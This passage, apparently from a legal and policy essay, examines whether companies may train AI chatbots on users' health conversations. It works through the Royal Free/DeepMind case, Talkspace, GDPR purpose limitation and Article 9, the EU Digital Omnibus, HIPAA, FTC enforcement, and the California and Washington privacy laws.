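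In a companion paper, Faden, Kass and colleagues propose an ethics for what is now usually called a "learning health system", one that routinely studies its own care. Whatever an activity is called, reviewers would ask how much it adds to patients' risks and burdens and how far it restricts their choices. Institutions would have a duty to keep learning from the care they give. More controversially, patients would have a duty to contribute, which for low-risk activities could mean taking part without giving specific consent.

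The main reply is that research can change what happens to a patient even when every treatment in the study is normal. In the same year, a dispute broke out over the SUPPORT trial, which had randomly assigned about 1,300 very premature babies to the higher or lower end of the range of oxygen levels then in use. More babies died in the lower group, and more of the survivors in the higher group had serious eye disease. Federal officials said the consent forms had not properly explained these risks. Defenders answered that every baby had received oxygen within the accepted range. But chance had decided which end each baby got, and parents could reasonably want to know that.

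Training a model on stored conversations changes nobody's treatment, so this reply has little force here. The risk comes from exposure of the conversations, and under the learning-system approach, oversight should increase with the risk. A company that trains on messages about depression and drinking might need more scrutiny than a hospital comparing two blood-pressure pills, even if the company calls its work improvement and the hospital calls its work research. Kass and Faden's argument therefore favors developers much less than it first appears to.

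Two worries do apply to chatbots. First, weighing risks case by case leaves more room for judgement, and a company judging its own training would have an incentive to find the risk low. A rule that sends all research to a committee is crude but harder to evade. Second, patients' duty to contribute depends on reciprocity. A health system owes its patients care and uses what it learns to improve that care. A chatbot company can end the service, raise the price or use what it learned to sell something else, so its users owe it much less.

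### Royal Free and DeepMind

English regulators had to decide whether building a clinical tool counts as care. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, agreed to develop an app with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, to detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The trust supplied identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, some going back years. The app, Streams, applied a standard NHS formula to blood results and alerted doctors, without using machine learning.

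The trust treated all this as direct care, for which it could rely on implied consent. Its case was reasonable for the app in use, because any patient might develop a kidney injury and the app could not warn doctors about people whose results it lacked. The trust also had to check that the alerts were safe before anyone relied on them.

The problem was the testing period, when DeepMind held the records but doctors were not yet using the app to treat patients. In February 2017 Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, told the trust that it had transferred the records to test the app, not to provide direct care. Implied consent therefore did not cover the transfer, and patients would not reasonably have expected it. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that the trust had broken that law by telling patients too little and failing to show that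 testing needed so many records. She did not fine the trust or stop the app, but she required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for future trials and commission an audit. The auditor, the law firm Linklaters, concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at that time was lawful.

Using the software on patients' data was thus direct care once doctors were using it, but not while engineers were testing it on the same data. The trust's patients stood to benefit from the testing, but that didn't make it care. A chatbot company that tests a new model on old conversations has a weaker claim to be providing care than the trust had, since no clinician is waiting to use the result to treat the people who wrote the conversations.

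### When the improved service is a new product

Talkspace, a US company, connects clients with therapists by text, audio and video, and keeps their exchanges. Proof News' investigation *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* reports that chief executive Jon Cohen told investors the company held 8 billion words and 140 million messages. Cohen said the data had helped train a "therapy companion" chatbot. Talkspace launched the chatbot, Tee, in June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* reports that Tee is based on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes.

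Cohen has said that the chatbot extends clinicians' reach, which would make it an improvement to the service clients signed up for. He has also said that Tee is not therapy, which would mean the company used what clients told their therapists to make something other than therapy. Its privacy policy discloses that it uses communications to "develop new products". US clients have no opt-out, though they can ask the company to delete their data, and the policy advises anyone uncomfortable with its practices not to use the service. In 2022 the company's chief legal officer wrote to three senators that treatment data was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". The senators had asked about data sharing with technology companies, but a client who read that answer would have had little reason to expect the company to use the data for a chatbot.

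Talkspace executives tell investors that the data is anonymised. If it meets HIPAA's standard for de-identification, the company didn't need patients' authorisation. HIPAA's special protection for psychotherapy notes probably wouldn't have applied either, because a platform's automatic log of every message doesn't seem to count as a therapist's separate notes. The law may therefore protect a therapist's brief private notes more than the whole conversation. Proof News reports that Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse, sued her former employer for pregnancy discrimination, and the employer's lawyers obtained a court order for her Talkspace records, including every message to her therapist. The case didn't involve model training, but a traditional therapist would have had no transcript to hand over.

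Some companies that automatically write up therapists' notes have terms that let them sell therapy records and use them to train other AI products, according to Jacobin's *Your Therapist’s Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025). Berries, a firm in the same business, told NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* that it deletes audio immediately and does not train on session content. Therapists can get their notes written either way, so it is hard to argue that the service requires training on their clients' sessions.

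Companies that sell medical-record software have far more data. In an interview in Healthcare Brew's *How safe are chatbots for health data?*, Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said that Epic, a leading US vendor, was training a language model on patient records, and that she had not yet been able to find out what consent it relied on. Epic has published work on similar models, including *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler and colleagues, 2025), which describes models trained on the de-identified records of 118 million people to predict patients' future medical events. Hospitals could use such models on their own patients, so the benefit may well return to the people in the records or to others like them. Even so, Epic is building its own product from data that its customers collected for care.

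Amazon's wording about its Health AI, one of several health chatbots released in early 2026, is harder to assess. The chatbot answers questions using people's medical information, and Christakis (2026), in *The Health AI Agent Rush*, reports that Amazon describes training on "abstracted patterns." An abstracted pattern might be a finding that many users misunderstand a certain cholesterol figure, which developers could act on without keeping anyone's words. It might also be a conversation with the names removed and the story intact, which most people would call training on the conversation. Christakis warns that a promise not to train foundation models on health data still leaves room for product analytics and quality improvement. She adds that federal law puts no limit on secondary use by such companies beyond their own commitments, which is slightly too strong. Nahra and Jessani note that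 the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies outside HIPAA that passed health data to advertisers without consent, but those cases concerned disclosure and give little guidance on a company training its own models.

### What does the use change?

These cases suggest classifying a use by whether it changes the help this person gets, the same service for other people, or a different product. Changing the person's own help is closest to care. Improving the same service for others is secondary use, but medicine often allows it without asking patients for permission, provided the organisation works on its own patients' data and uses no more than it needs. Using the data for a different product requires separate permission.

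The test has to be applied to the service the person came for, such as an explanation of her lab results. If a company may define its service as "a general assistant", everything it sells counts as the same service. The change in the service also has to depend on her data, and leaving one person's conversation out of millions would almost never make her next answer worse.

If the woman with the lab report complains that the chatbot misread the units, an engineer who opens her conversation and corrects the answer is helping her. If he then looks through other people's uploads for the same fault, his work is similar to a hospital's audit of its own errors. He needs the conversations that show the fault only until it is fixed, and he doesn't need to put any of them into a training set.

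Safety review passes the test most easily when its purpose is to see whether the user needs urgent help. But that purpose doesn't justify every later use of the conversation. If the company adds the flagged conversations to the training data for its next chatbot, it will have collected its most sensitive examples through the kind of review that people are most likely to accept.

Evaluation means running a new model on test questions and scoring the answers before release. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it carries less risk than training, and a company that skipped it would be careless. But in the Royal Free case, the closest precedent, regulators did not accept that responsible testing counted as care. Developers can write test questions themselves or collect them from volunteers, and use real conversations only where neither works.

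Fine-tuning could count as either quality improvement or product development. If a company uses conversations about lab results to adjust a model that only explains lab results, it is improving the same service for other people, much as a hospital does when it builds a tool for its own patients. If it uses those conversations to tune a general model that also writes code and advertising copy, most of the improvement is unrelated to what the user asked for. According to the British study of impact assessments, when a single system learns continuously, one person's data may serve her own care, the model's improvement, other people's care and the vendor's profits all at once. A company that can't separate those uses should ask for the permission required for the use furthest from the person's own care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical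 society SAGES, similarly distinguishes consent to AI in a patient's treatment from consent to the reuse of her data for AI development.

General pretraining is the clearest case of a different product. Her message would become one example among a vast number in a model that may power products nobody has thought of yet. The company's best argument is that a more capable model also gives better health answers. That is true, but training on textbooks and websites also makes a model more capable, so it is no particular reason to use what she wrote about her depression.

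## Purpose limitation and whether training is a compatible purpose

Chatbot companies usually fall outside the laws written for doctors and hospitals, but general privacy law applies to them, and some of it limits how they can reuse data collected for another purpose. The European Union has the most detailed rules of this kind. A company there must assess whether a new purpose is compatible with the one it collected the data for, and it must meet a separate, stricter condition before using health data at all. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so protection depends largely on what the company promised and which state the user lives in.

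### What the GDPR requires when a purpose changes

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU. Under Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Processing means almost anything a company can do with data, including training a model on a conversation.

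If the person has not consented to the new purpose and no law provides for it, the company has to apply the test in Article 6(4). It must consider, among other things, the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. The regulation offers no system for scoring these criteria, and neither does PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility*, which quotes them in guidance for researchers. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, takes "context" to include the trust between the person and the company and what the person could reasonably expect, and says the test gets stricter as the consequences get more serious.

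According to Recital 50, a company that processes data for a compatible purpose needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed it to collect the data. The recital, reprinted in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, ends with a limit on further processing that conflicts with a "legal, professional or other binding obligation of secrecy". A doctor owes her patients such a duty, but a chatbot company normally owes its users none, so the recital's most direct protection for a patient's confidences does little for the woman with the lab report.

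A company that lists training among its original purposes avoids the compatibility test, but it still needs a legal basis for the training under Article 6. It must also state the purpose specifically, and European regulators have long regarded phrases such as "improving users' experience" as too general. The test therefore matters most for conversations that a company already holds when it decides to train on them, which may include years of private messages from people who signed up under different terms.

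### The lab report under the five factors

Suppose the terms the woman accepted said the company would use her conversations to provide the service. A year later, the company wants to add the conversations to the training data for its next general model.

The two purposes are related, because a model trained on many questions about lab reports may explain the next report better. But she asked about one abnormal value, and most of what a general model does has nothing to do with that. A company that tuned only a lab-report service could show a much closer link.

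The context also weighs against treating training as a compatible purpose, because she typed into a private window to get help with her health. The company could reply that she is a software firm's customer, not a patient, and that many people now know AI companies train on user data. But knowing this about the industry does not mean she would expect it of a company whose terms said something else.

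The nature of the data is the easiest factor to apply. Article 6(4) specifically mentions special-category data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, and a lab report with a mention of depression consists almost entirely of such data. A user's remark about her husband's drinking is arguably health data about him.

Consequences are harder to judge. Training makes no decision about her, whereas an insurer reading the same report might. A model is unlikely to reproduce one particular conversation out of millions, but if it did, the passage could include a diagnosis and the name of her clinic, and the company could not easily take it back. Staff or contractors may also read conversations while preparing them for training, which is a more ordinary and probably more likely form of exposure.

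The company has the most control over safeguards. It can remove names and dates, exclude uploaded files, and give users notice and time to object before training begins. These steps would help, although a detailed story can identify someone even without a name. The best safeguard would be to leave health conversations out of the training data altogether, but then the company would have no training on her conversation to justify.

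Together, these factors make it unlikely that the company could train a general model on her old conversation. Tuning a lab-report product on it, with names removed and proper notice, might or might not count as a compatible purpose. Correcting the misread units she complained about would easily count as one.

### Could the company call training research?

Under Article 5(1)(b), scientific research and statistics count as compatible with the original purpose if the company follows Article 89, which requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation and the use of anonymous data wherever that is enough. A company could therefore skip the five factors if its training qualified as scientific research.

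The GDPR's recitals interpret research broadly to include privately funded work and technological development, so a company's commercial motive does not prevent its training from counting as research. But a company that trains its product on users' messages and publishes little about it looks more like it is developing a product than doing research. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May 2026 draft of GDPR amendments, would have regulators judge each case on its objective features and not only on the company's own description. Under the draft, research is also expected to add to society's general knowledge, although the results may serve commercial interests too.

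For health data, the GDPR's presumption that research is a compatible purpose is not enough on its own. The research exception in Article 9 applies only where EU or national law provides a basis for the research, so a company cannot create that basis by adopting a research policy. The EHDS and its permits will provide part of the legal basis for data from hospitals and other holders.

### Why health data needs a second permission

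Article 9 prohibits processing data about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life, among other matters, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. The exceptions that might matter to a chatbot company are explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", care provided by someone under a duty of professional secrecy, and research with a basis in law. The list does not include performance of a contract or a company's legitimate interest, which is the basis most AI developers rely on for training.

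Article 6(4) concerns how close the new purpose is to the old one. Article 9 determines whether the company may process this kind of data at all, so a company can satisfy the compatibility test and still break Article 9. For example, a firm that tunes a lab-report service on its users' lab reports has about as strong an argument for compatibility as any developer could make, but it could not credibly argue that health data got into the training set by accident.

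Even answering the woman's question requires an exception under Article 9, and explicit consent is the most plausible one. Her consent to have her results explained does not cover training, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific. The company would have to ask her separately for consent to training, and still answer her question if she refused.

In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them. It held that the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. The court also held that it does not matter whether the company was looking for sensitive data. Read strictly, this would prevent a company from training on almost any large collection of unfiltered chats. ztfr.eu's *The Digital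 Omnibus and AI* observes that AI training "runs straight into this rule".

### What the European Data Protection Board decided, and left out

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority, which supervises many of the large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board, a body of the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on AI models. The Board replied in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which is still its main statement on training.

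The opinion accepts that a company may be able to train on personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, if it meets three conditions. It must identify a lawful and clearly stated interest; the Board's example is developing a conversational agent to assist users. It must need the data and have no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Regulators should consider what those people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, the nature of the service, its privacy settings, and whether the data were public.

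Several of these considerations also appear in the compatibility test, and most of them weigh against training on the woman's private conversation. A visible setting that let her refuse training would help the company's case, and so would measures beyond those the GDPR requires. The EDPB leaves each case to national regulators, who could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot in different countries.

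According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the Board expressly excluded special-category data and the compatibility of purposes from its opinion. These are the two issues that matter most for health conversations. A developer can therefore cite the opinion to support training on ordinary chats, but not on a lab report.

The Board considered what happens to a model after unlawful training. If the model contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the breach makes its use unlawful too. Another company that deploys the model should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. But if the developer makes the model anonymous, so that the chance of extracting anyone's data is insignificant, the GDPR no longer covers its operation,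 and the earlier breach should not affect it. A company could therefore train unlawfully and keep using the model, provided it could prove anonymity. Regulators could still fine it for the training, and some have ordered companies to delete models.

### Meta in Cologne and OpenAI in Rome

In spring 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025. On a preliminary view, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would serve that interest as well. The posts were already public, Meta had told users about its plans, and users could object or make their posts private.

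The court also had to deal with Article 9's prohibition, since people write about their health on Facebook. It reasoned that users who posted publicly had made their own data public themselves. For other people mentioned in those posts, it read the prohibition narrowly, as taking effect only when the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. The judges took this reading from case law on search engines, which also handle large amounts of sensitive material without looking for it.

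Very little of this would help a company that wanted to train on private chats. The woman has not made her lab report public, and she has no public profile to switch to private. The reasoning about other people might apply to her husband, but he is unlikely to know that the company has any information about him to remove. The ruling came from one regional court in summary proceedings, and courts elsewhere need not follow it.

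Italy's case against OpenAI concerned a chatbot's own users. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. It lifted the block after OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly and gave people a way to object to training. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, finding among other failings that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

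The Garante's decision was for a while the clearest European example of a regulator punishing a chatbot company over training, but its annulment leaves it with little value as a precedent. Even before the annulment, the decision addressed whether OpenAI had chosen a legal basis in time, not whether training on health conversations could ever have one.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing these rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, add an article to the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, and create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in training sets. The part of the package that delayed deadlines in the EU's AI Act took effect in July 2026, but legislators are still negotiating the part on data.

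The European dentists' association CED (2026) objected that, under the narrower definition, a company could sell data or use it to train AI without following the GDPR's rules on sensitive information. The EU's data protection regulators also opposed the definition. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators considered the article on AI unnecessary because the Board's opinion had already confirmed that legitimate interest could be a basis for training.

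The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, reversed their position on the AI article. In April 2026 they opposed it, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October, when the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position, the article was back as Article 88bis. Some governments had resisted to the end. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify the use of real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to naming one technology in a law that had so far named none. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final text, although Germany had pushed harder than anyone for looser rules.

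Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make nearly all processing "in the context of AI" lawful, including training on chats that people wrote decades ago. Cornelißen argues in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because relying on legitimate interest requires it. If he is right, the article mostly confirms current practice. The weighing could still become a formality, since a company could cite the article as the legislature's own judgement that training is legitimate.

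The Council's text also confirms the right to object under Article 21, whatever legal basis a company uses. This right is narrower than an ordinary opt-out because people normally have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. An objection is also largely theoretical once training is complete, as ztfr.eu notes, so people need to object before then.

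The proposed exception for health and other special-category data is tighter. As Cornelißen describes it, a training set may contain such data only as an incidental remnant, and a company may not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

In its draft of May 2026, the Council of the EU says the exception should not cover special-category data "collected through prompts" while a system is in use. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported the same exclusion at the time. It would settle the woman's case, because her lab report and her remark about depression reached the company through prompts. Cornelißen does not mention the exclusion in his account of the October text. Without the exclusion,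 the woman would have to argue that a company that invites people to ask about their health cannot call the resulting data incidental. That argument would be good against a health chatbot but weaker against a general assistant that merely fails to filter its chats.

The Council also left the definition of personal data alone but added a rule on pseudonymised data. Such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people it describes. A chatbot company that replaced names with codes would still be bound by the GDPR, but another developer that received the coded conversations for training might not be. Whether it was would depend on how easily it could work out who wrote them, and identifying details are harder to remove from long personal conversations than from rows of blood results.

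The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Of its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, has ruled out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants real deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament is ready, which Rudl expects in February 2027. For now, the existing GDPR applies in full.

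### Why HIPAA usually stops short of the chatbot

In the United States, HIPAA binds the hospital that produced the woman's lab report, but not a chatbot company she sends it to. When she downloads the report and uploads it to a chatbot, she is the one disclosing it, and HIPAA does not restrict what patients do with their own records. The company is not a provider or an insurer, and it is not working for one.

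After OpenAI invited users to connect their medical records to ChatGPT in January 2026, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told Harvard Law Today that people who do so may be "at the mercy" of the company's own privacy rules, which can change. He also contrasted the upload with a medical referral. A doctor who refers a patient with a breast lump to a surgeon sends the scans and relevant history but leaves out a psychiatric record from ten years ago. A patient who uploads her whole chart gives the company far more than it needs to answer her.

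If a hospital offers the chatbot to its patients, however, the company is the hospital's contractor and HIPAA limits its use of the conversations, though it remains uncertain whether developing a model counts as hospital operations. The same woman could therefore use the same company's model in two browser windows, and HIPAA would cover only one of them.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

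Outside HIPAA, the main federal protection is a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In February 2023 the FTC acted against GoodRx, a prescription discount company. GoodRx had told users that it would not share their health information with advertisers, but it had given details of their medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others. The company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

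A month later the FTC announced a similar case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. People looking for a therapist filled in a questionnaire about issues such as depression and suicidal thoughts, and the company promised to keep their answers private. According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave advertising platforms users' email addresses and disclosed that they had sought therapy, to find more customers like them. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, mostly for refunds.

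In its complaint against BetterHelp, the FTC challenged the disclosure of health information to outsiders and also treated using that information without express consent as unfair in itself. On that theory, the FTC could challenge training even if the data never left the company. BetterHelp settled, so no court has ruled on the theory.

FTC staff addressed AI training more directly in February 2024. They warned companies that starting to use people's data for AI training could be unfair or deceptive if they disclosed it only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms. The year before, the FTC had accused the genetic-testing firm 1Health of a similar change, rewriting its privacy policy to allow wider sharing of data it already held.

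The FTC's warning resembles purpose limitation, but it protects people from a change of purpose only if the company previously told them something different. A company that states on its first day that it will train on every conversation, including health questions, has broken no promise. Under the GDPR, such an announcement would avoid the compatibility test but not Article 9, which has no equivalent in American federal law.

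### California's reasonable expectations rule

California comes closer to the European approach. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, larger businesses may use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which they collected it. State regulations require the purpose to match what an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect, based on factors such as the consumer's relationship with the business, the kind of information, and how clearly the business disclosed the use. A business needs consent for any use outside these limits.

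In the regulations' examples, using a customer's information to repair faults in the service she asked for has a strong link to her expectations, while using information from a cloud storage service to develop an unrelated facial recognition product has a weak one. Training a chatbot to misread fewer lab reports resembles the repair. Training a general model on someone's account of her depression resembles the facial recognition product, although the company would say that its next chatbot is related to its last one. The regulations leave room for that argument and give weight to clear disclosure, so a prominent notice might be enough to make training a compatible purpose.

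Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, including health information, but this is an opt-out. California's medical confidentiality law may offer more protection, because it treats some businesses that provide software for managing medical information as health care providers. It could cover a product that stores users' medical records, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot.

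### Washington's law on consumer health data

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closest to applying medicine's distinction between primary and secondary use to consumer apps. Legislators wrote it for companies of any size outside HIPAA. It has applied to most of them since March 2024, and small businesses had three more months to comply.

A company may collect consumer health data only with the person's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service that she has requested. The definition of "collect" is unusually wide and includes retaining data, drawing inferences from them and processing them in any manner, so a company that already holds a conversation collects it again by training on it. The woman's request for an explanation of her lab report allows the company to use her data to answer her. Training the next model needs her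 consent, unless the company can show that the answer she asked for depends on that training.

Consent must be a clear, voluntary and specific act, and a company cannot obtain it through general terms of use or a deceptive design. Sharing data with others requires a separate consent. To sell the data, the company needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer, states the purpose and expires after a year, much like the form HIPAA requires. People can also sue under the state's consumer protection law, while few American privacy statutes let individuals sue. The first private lawsuit, against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, so it is unlikely to settle much about training.

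Unlike medicine's rule, Washington's act separates uses the person requested from uses she did not, and the request need not concern care. If she asks for a diet plan or a horoscope based on her symptoms, the company may use them to produce it. The act is stricter than medicine in other ways. A hospital can audit its records without asking anyone, and a board can waive authorisation for research. The act makes exceptions for matters such as security, fraud and some supervised research, but it has no general exception for improving a service. An engineer who searched thousands of users' uploads for misread units would have to argue that the work was necessary to the service those users had requested.

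Read literally, the exception for requested services applies only when the person the data are about made the request. The husband requested nothing, so if his wife's remark about his drinking counts as linkable to him, the company might need his consent even to use it in answering her. The legislators probably did not intend that, and a court might avoid it. But the literal reading also gives him a strong case against training, because his wife's consent would not count as his.

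The act does not cover de-identified data if the company takes reasonable steps against re-identification and publicly commits not to attempt it. A developer that wants to train without asking users will therefore try to show that its conversations are de-identified, as hospital software vendors do under HIPAA. Nevada passed a similar law in 2023 but did not let individuals sue.

| Law | Training on health conversations without consent | Training that needs consent | What remains open |
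|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only under a narrow exception, such as research with a basis in law | Most training on chats that contain health data | Stray health data in large sets, until legislators settle the Digital Omnibus |
| HIPAA | Unrestricted for most consumer chatbots, because the law does not apply | None, for the same reason | Chatbots that hospitals offer to their patients |
| FTC rules | Allowed if it matches what the company has told users | In practice, training on data collected under a promise not to train | Whether training on health data without express consent is unfair in itself |
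| California | Allowed if users would reasonably expect it, or if it is disclosed and compatible with the context | Any other training | Whether the next general model is close enough to the current chatbot |
| Washington | Allowed on de-identified data | Nearly all other training | Whether a company can call training necessary to the service |

### Bills in Congress

Federal legislators have proposed several ways to close HIPAA's gap. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in June on a proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. The proposal covers the same two kinds of data as the Health and Location Data Protection Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2022 to stop data brokers from trading in them. That bill never became law, and the new proposal does not appear to have passed either.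 A ban on sales would stop a chatbot company from selling the woman's lab report to a broker, but not from training its own model on it.

Two earlier bills would do more. In November 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy proposed extending protections like HIPAA's to health apps and wearable devices. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data without express prior consent. That bill is not limited to health data, so nobody would have to decide whether a remark about a husband's drinking was medical. Neither bill appears to have become law.

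## Which conversations and uploads count as sensitive

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would cover all personal data, but narrower rules need a way to determine whether they cover, for example, a remark about a husband's drinking. Under HIPAA, that depends on who holds the data. Under the GDPR, it depends on what the data reveal, and under the chatbot companies' own rules, on where in the product the user entered them.

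### Who holds the data

A hospital has to protect nearly everything in a patient's file, including her diagnosis, her address and a nurse's note that she is getting divorced. Nobody has to sort the medical facts from the rest. Medical secrecy has worked this way since the Hippocratic Oath. This suits patients, who often can't tell which of their remarks are medically relevant and may not realize, for example, that a divorce could explain their insomnia.

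HIPAA usually doesn't cover consumer chatbots, even those that deal only with health. *Can I Trust This Chatbot?* (Yener, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 popular health chatbot apps in the United States, including symptom checkers and therapy bots. One of the symptom checkers had more than ten million downloads.

A hospital has a file on someone because it is caring for her, so it makes sense to treat the whole file as medical. But a chatbot company also holds people's spreadsheets, school essays and holiday plans. If Congress added chatbot companies to the list of holders, it would have to treat all of that as medical records or go back to sorting it by content.

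### What the data reveal

The GDPR's rules on special-category data apply well beyond medicine. So does Washington's law on consumer health data, which also covers health information that a company infers from other data. Text that only hints at an illness is harder to classify. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has ruled twice that hints can be enough to make data special-category.

A Lithuanian case, C-184/20, reached the court first. Heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published part of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. That name isn't sensitive in itself, but a reader can often deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" religion or political opinions and data "concerning" health or sex life. The Advocate General, who advises the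 judges, had observed that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link than "revealing" does. In its August 2022 judgment, the CJEU refused to treat some kinds of sensitive data differently on that basis. The law firm note *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, by Van Bael & Bellis, explains that publishing the partner's name counted as processing sensitive data.

A dispute between two German pharmacists is a closer parallel to chatbot conversations. One sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, and the other sued because customers had not consented to the use of their health data. The CJEU ruled in *Lindenapotheke* (2024) that such an order is health data because it links a medicine and its uses to a person with a name and address. This holds even though the customer may be buying for someone else and an inference about their health may be wrong,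 and whether or not the seller has any interest in making one. The court added that an order can reveal the health of another identifiable person, such as a relative the customer mentions in a message about it.

The pharmacist can still take orders, but needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent. The ruling also lets countries allow competitors to sue over GDPR breaches. A company that trained on health conversations without consent might therefore face a claim from a competitor as well as a regulator.

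Most chatbot accounts include an email address or payment details, so the company can usually link a conversation to a person. If buying hay fever tablets reveals something about the buyer's health, asking a chatbot which ones to buy reveals at least as much. But questions vary more than orders do. Someone who asks how insulin works may have diabetes, or may be a nursing student or a parent helping with homework. The court requires only "a certain degree of probability" and has not said how much is enough. A regulator would almost certainly treat a request for a diabetic meal plan as health data, but not a request for a soup recipe. Lawyers could argue either way about a request for low-sugar desserts.

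The test also depends on what someone could deduce, and software is getting better at deduction. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who were paid to donate them. They removed every message that their filter flagged as stating the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked an open language model to guess the writer's traits from the rest. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, was 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. For 212 of the Indian donors, it was 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference.

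The religion score overstates the model's ability, since most Indians are Hindu, and the voting score is weak. But the model was Llama 3.3, from 2024, which is far less capable than today's best models. Llama 3.3 also made systematic mistakes, classifying half of the women as men, largely because they had asked about technical subjects. Under the CJEU's reasoning, an inference about someone's religion counts as sensitive data even if it is wrong.

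Taken literally, this would make almost every long chat history sensitive. The court's earlier ruling against Meta also extends the prohibition to a whole mixed collection if a company cannot separate out the sensitive items. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, because email services and search engines would then need an Article 9 exception for nearly everything they store. Regulators could instead ask what a company's systems are likely to deduce in normal operation, but the two judgments give that narrower test little support.

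### How much of it there is

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, which comes to billions of messages a week. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million did so every day. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) puts the weekly figure at more than 300 million people.

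Outside researchers found similar or higher rates in donated chat logs. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analyses the full set of donations from the same four countries, which contains 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people. Software grouped the conversations by topic, and a language model then sorted the health-related groups by type, such as questions about symptoms. The researchers counted 15,555 health conversations, or 7.7 per cent, with rates from 5.4 per cent in Pakistan to 11.6 per cent in Brazil. General health information was the largest type in every country, and questions about symptoms and existing conditions made up roughly a third.

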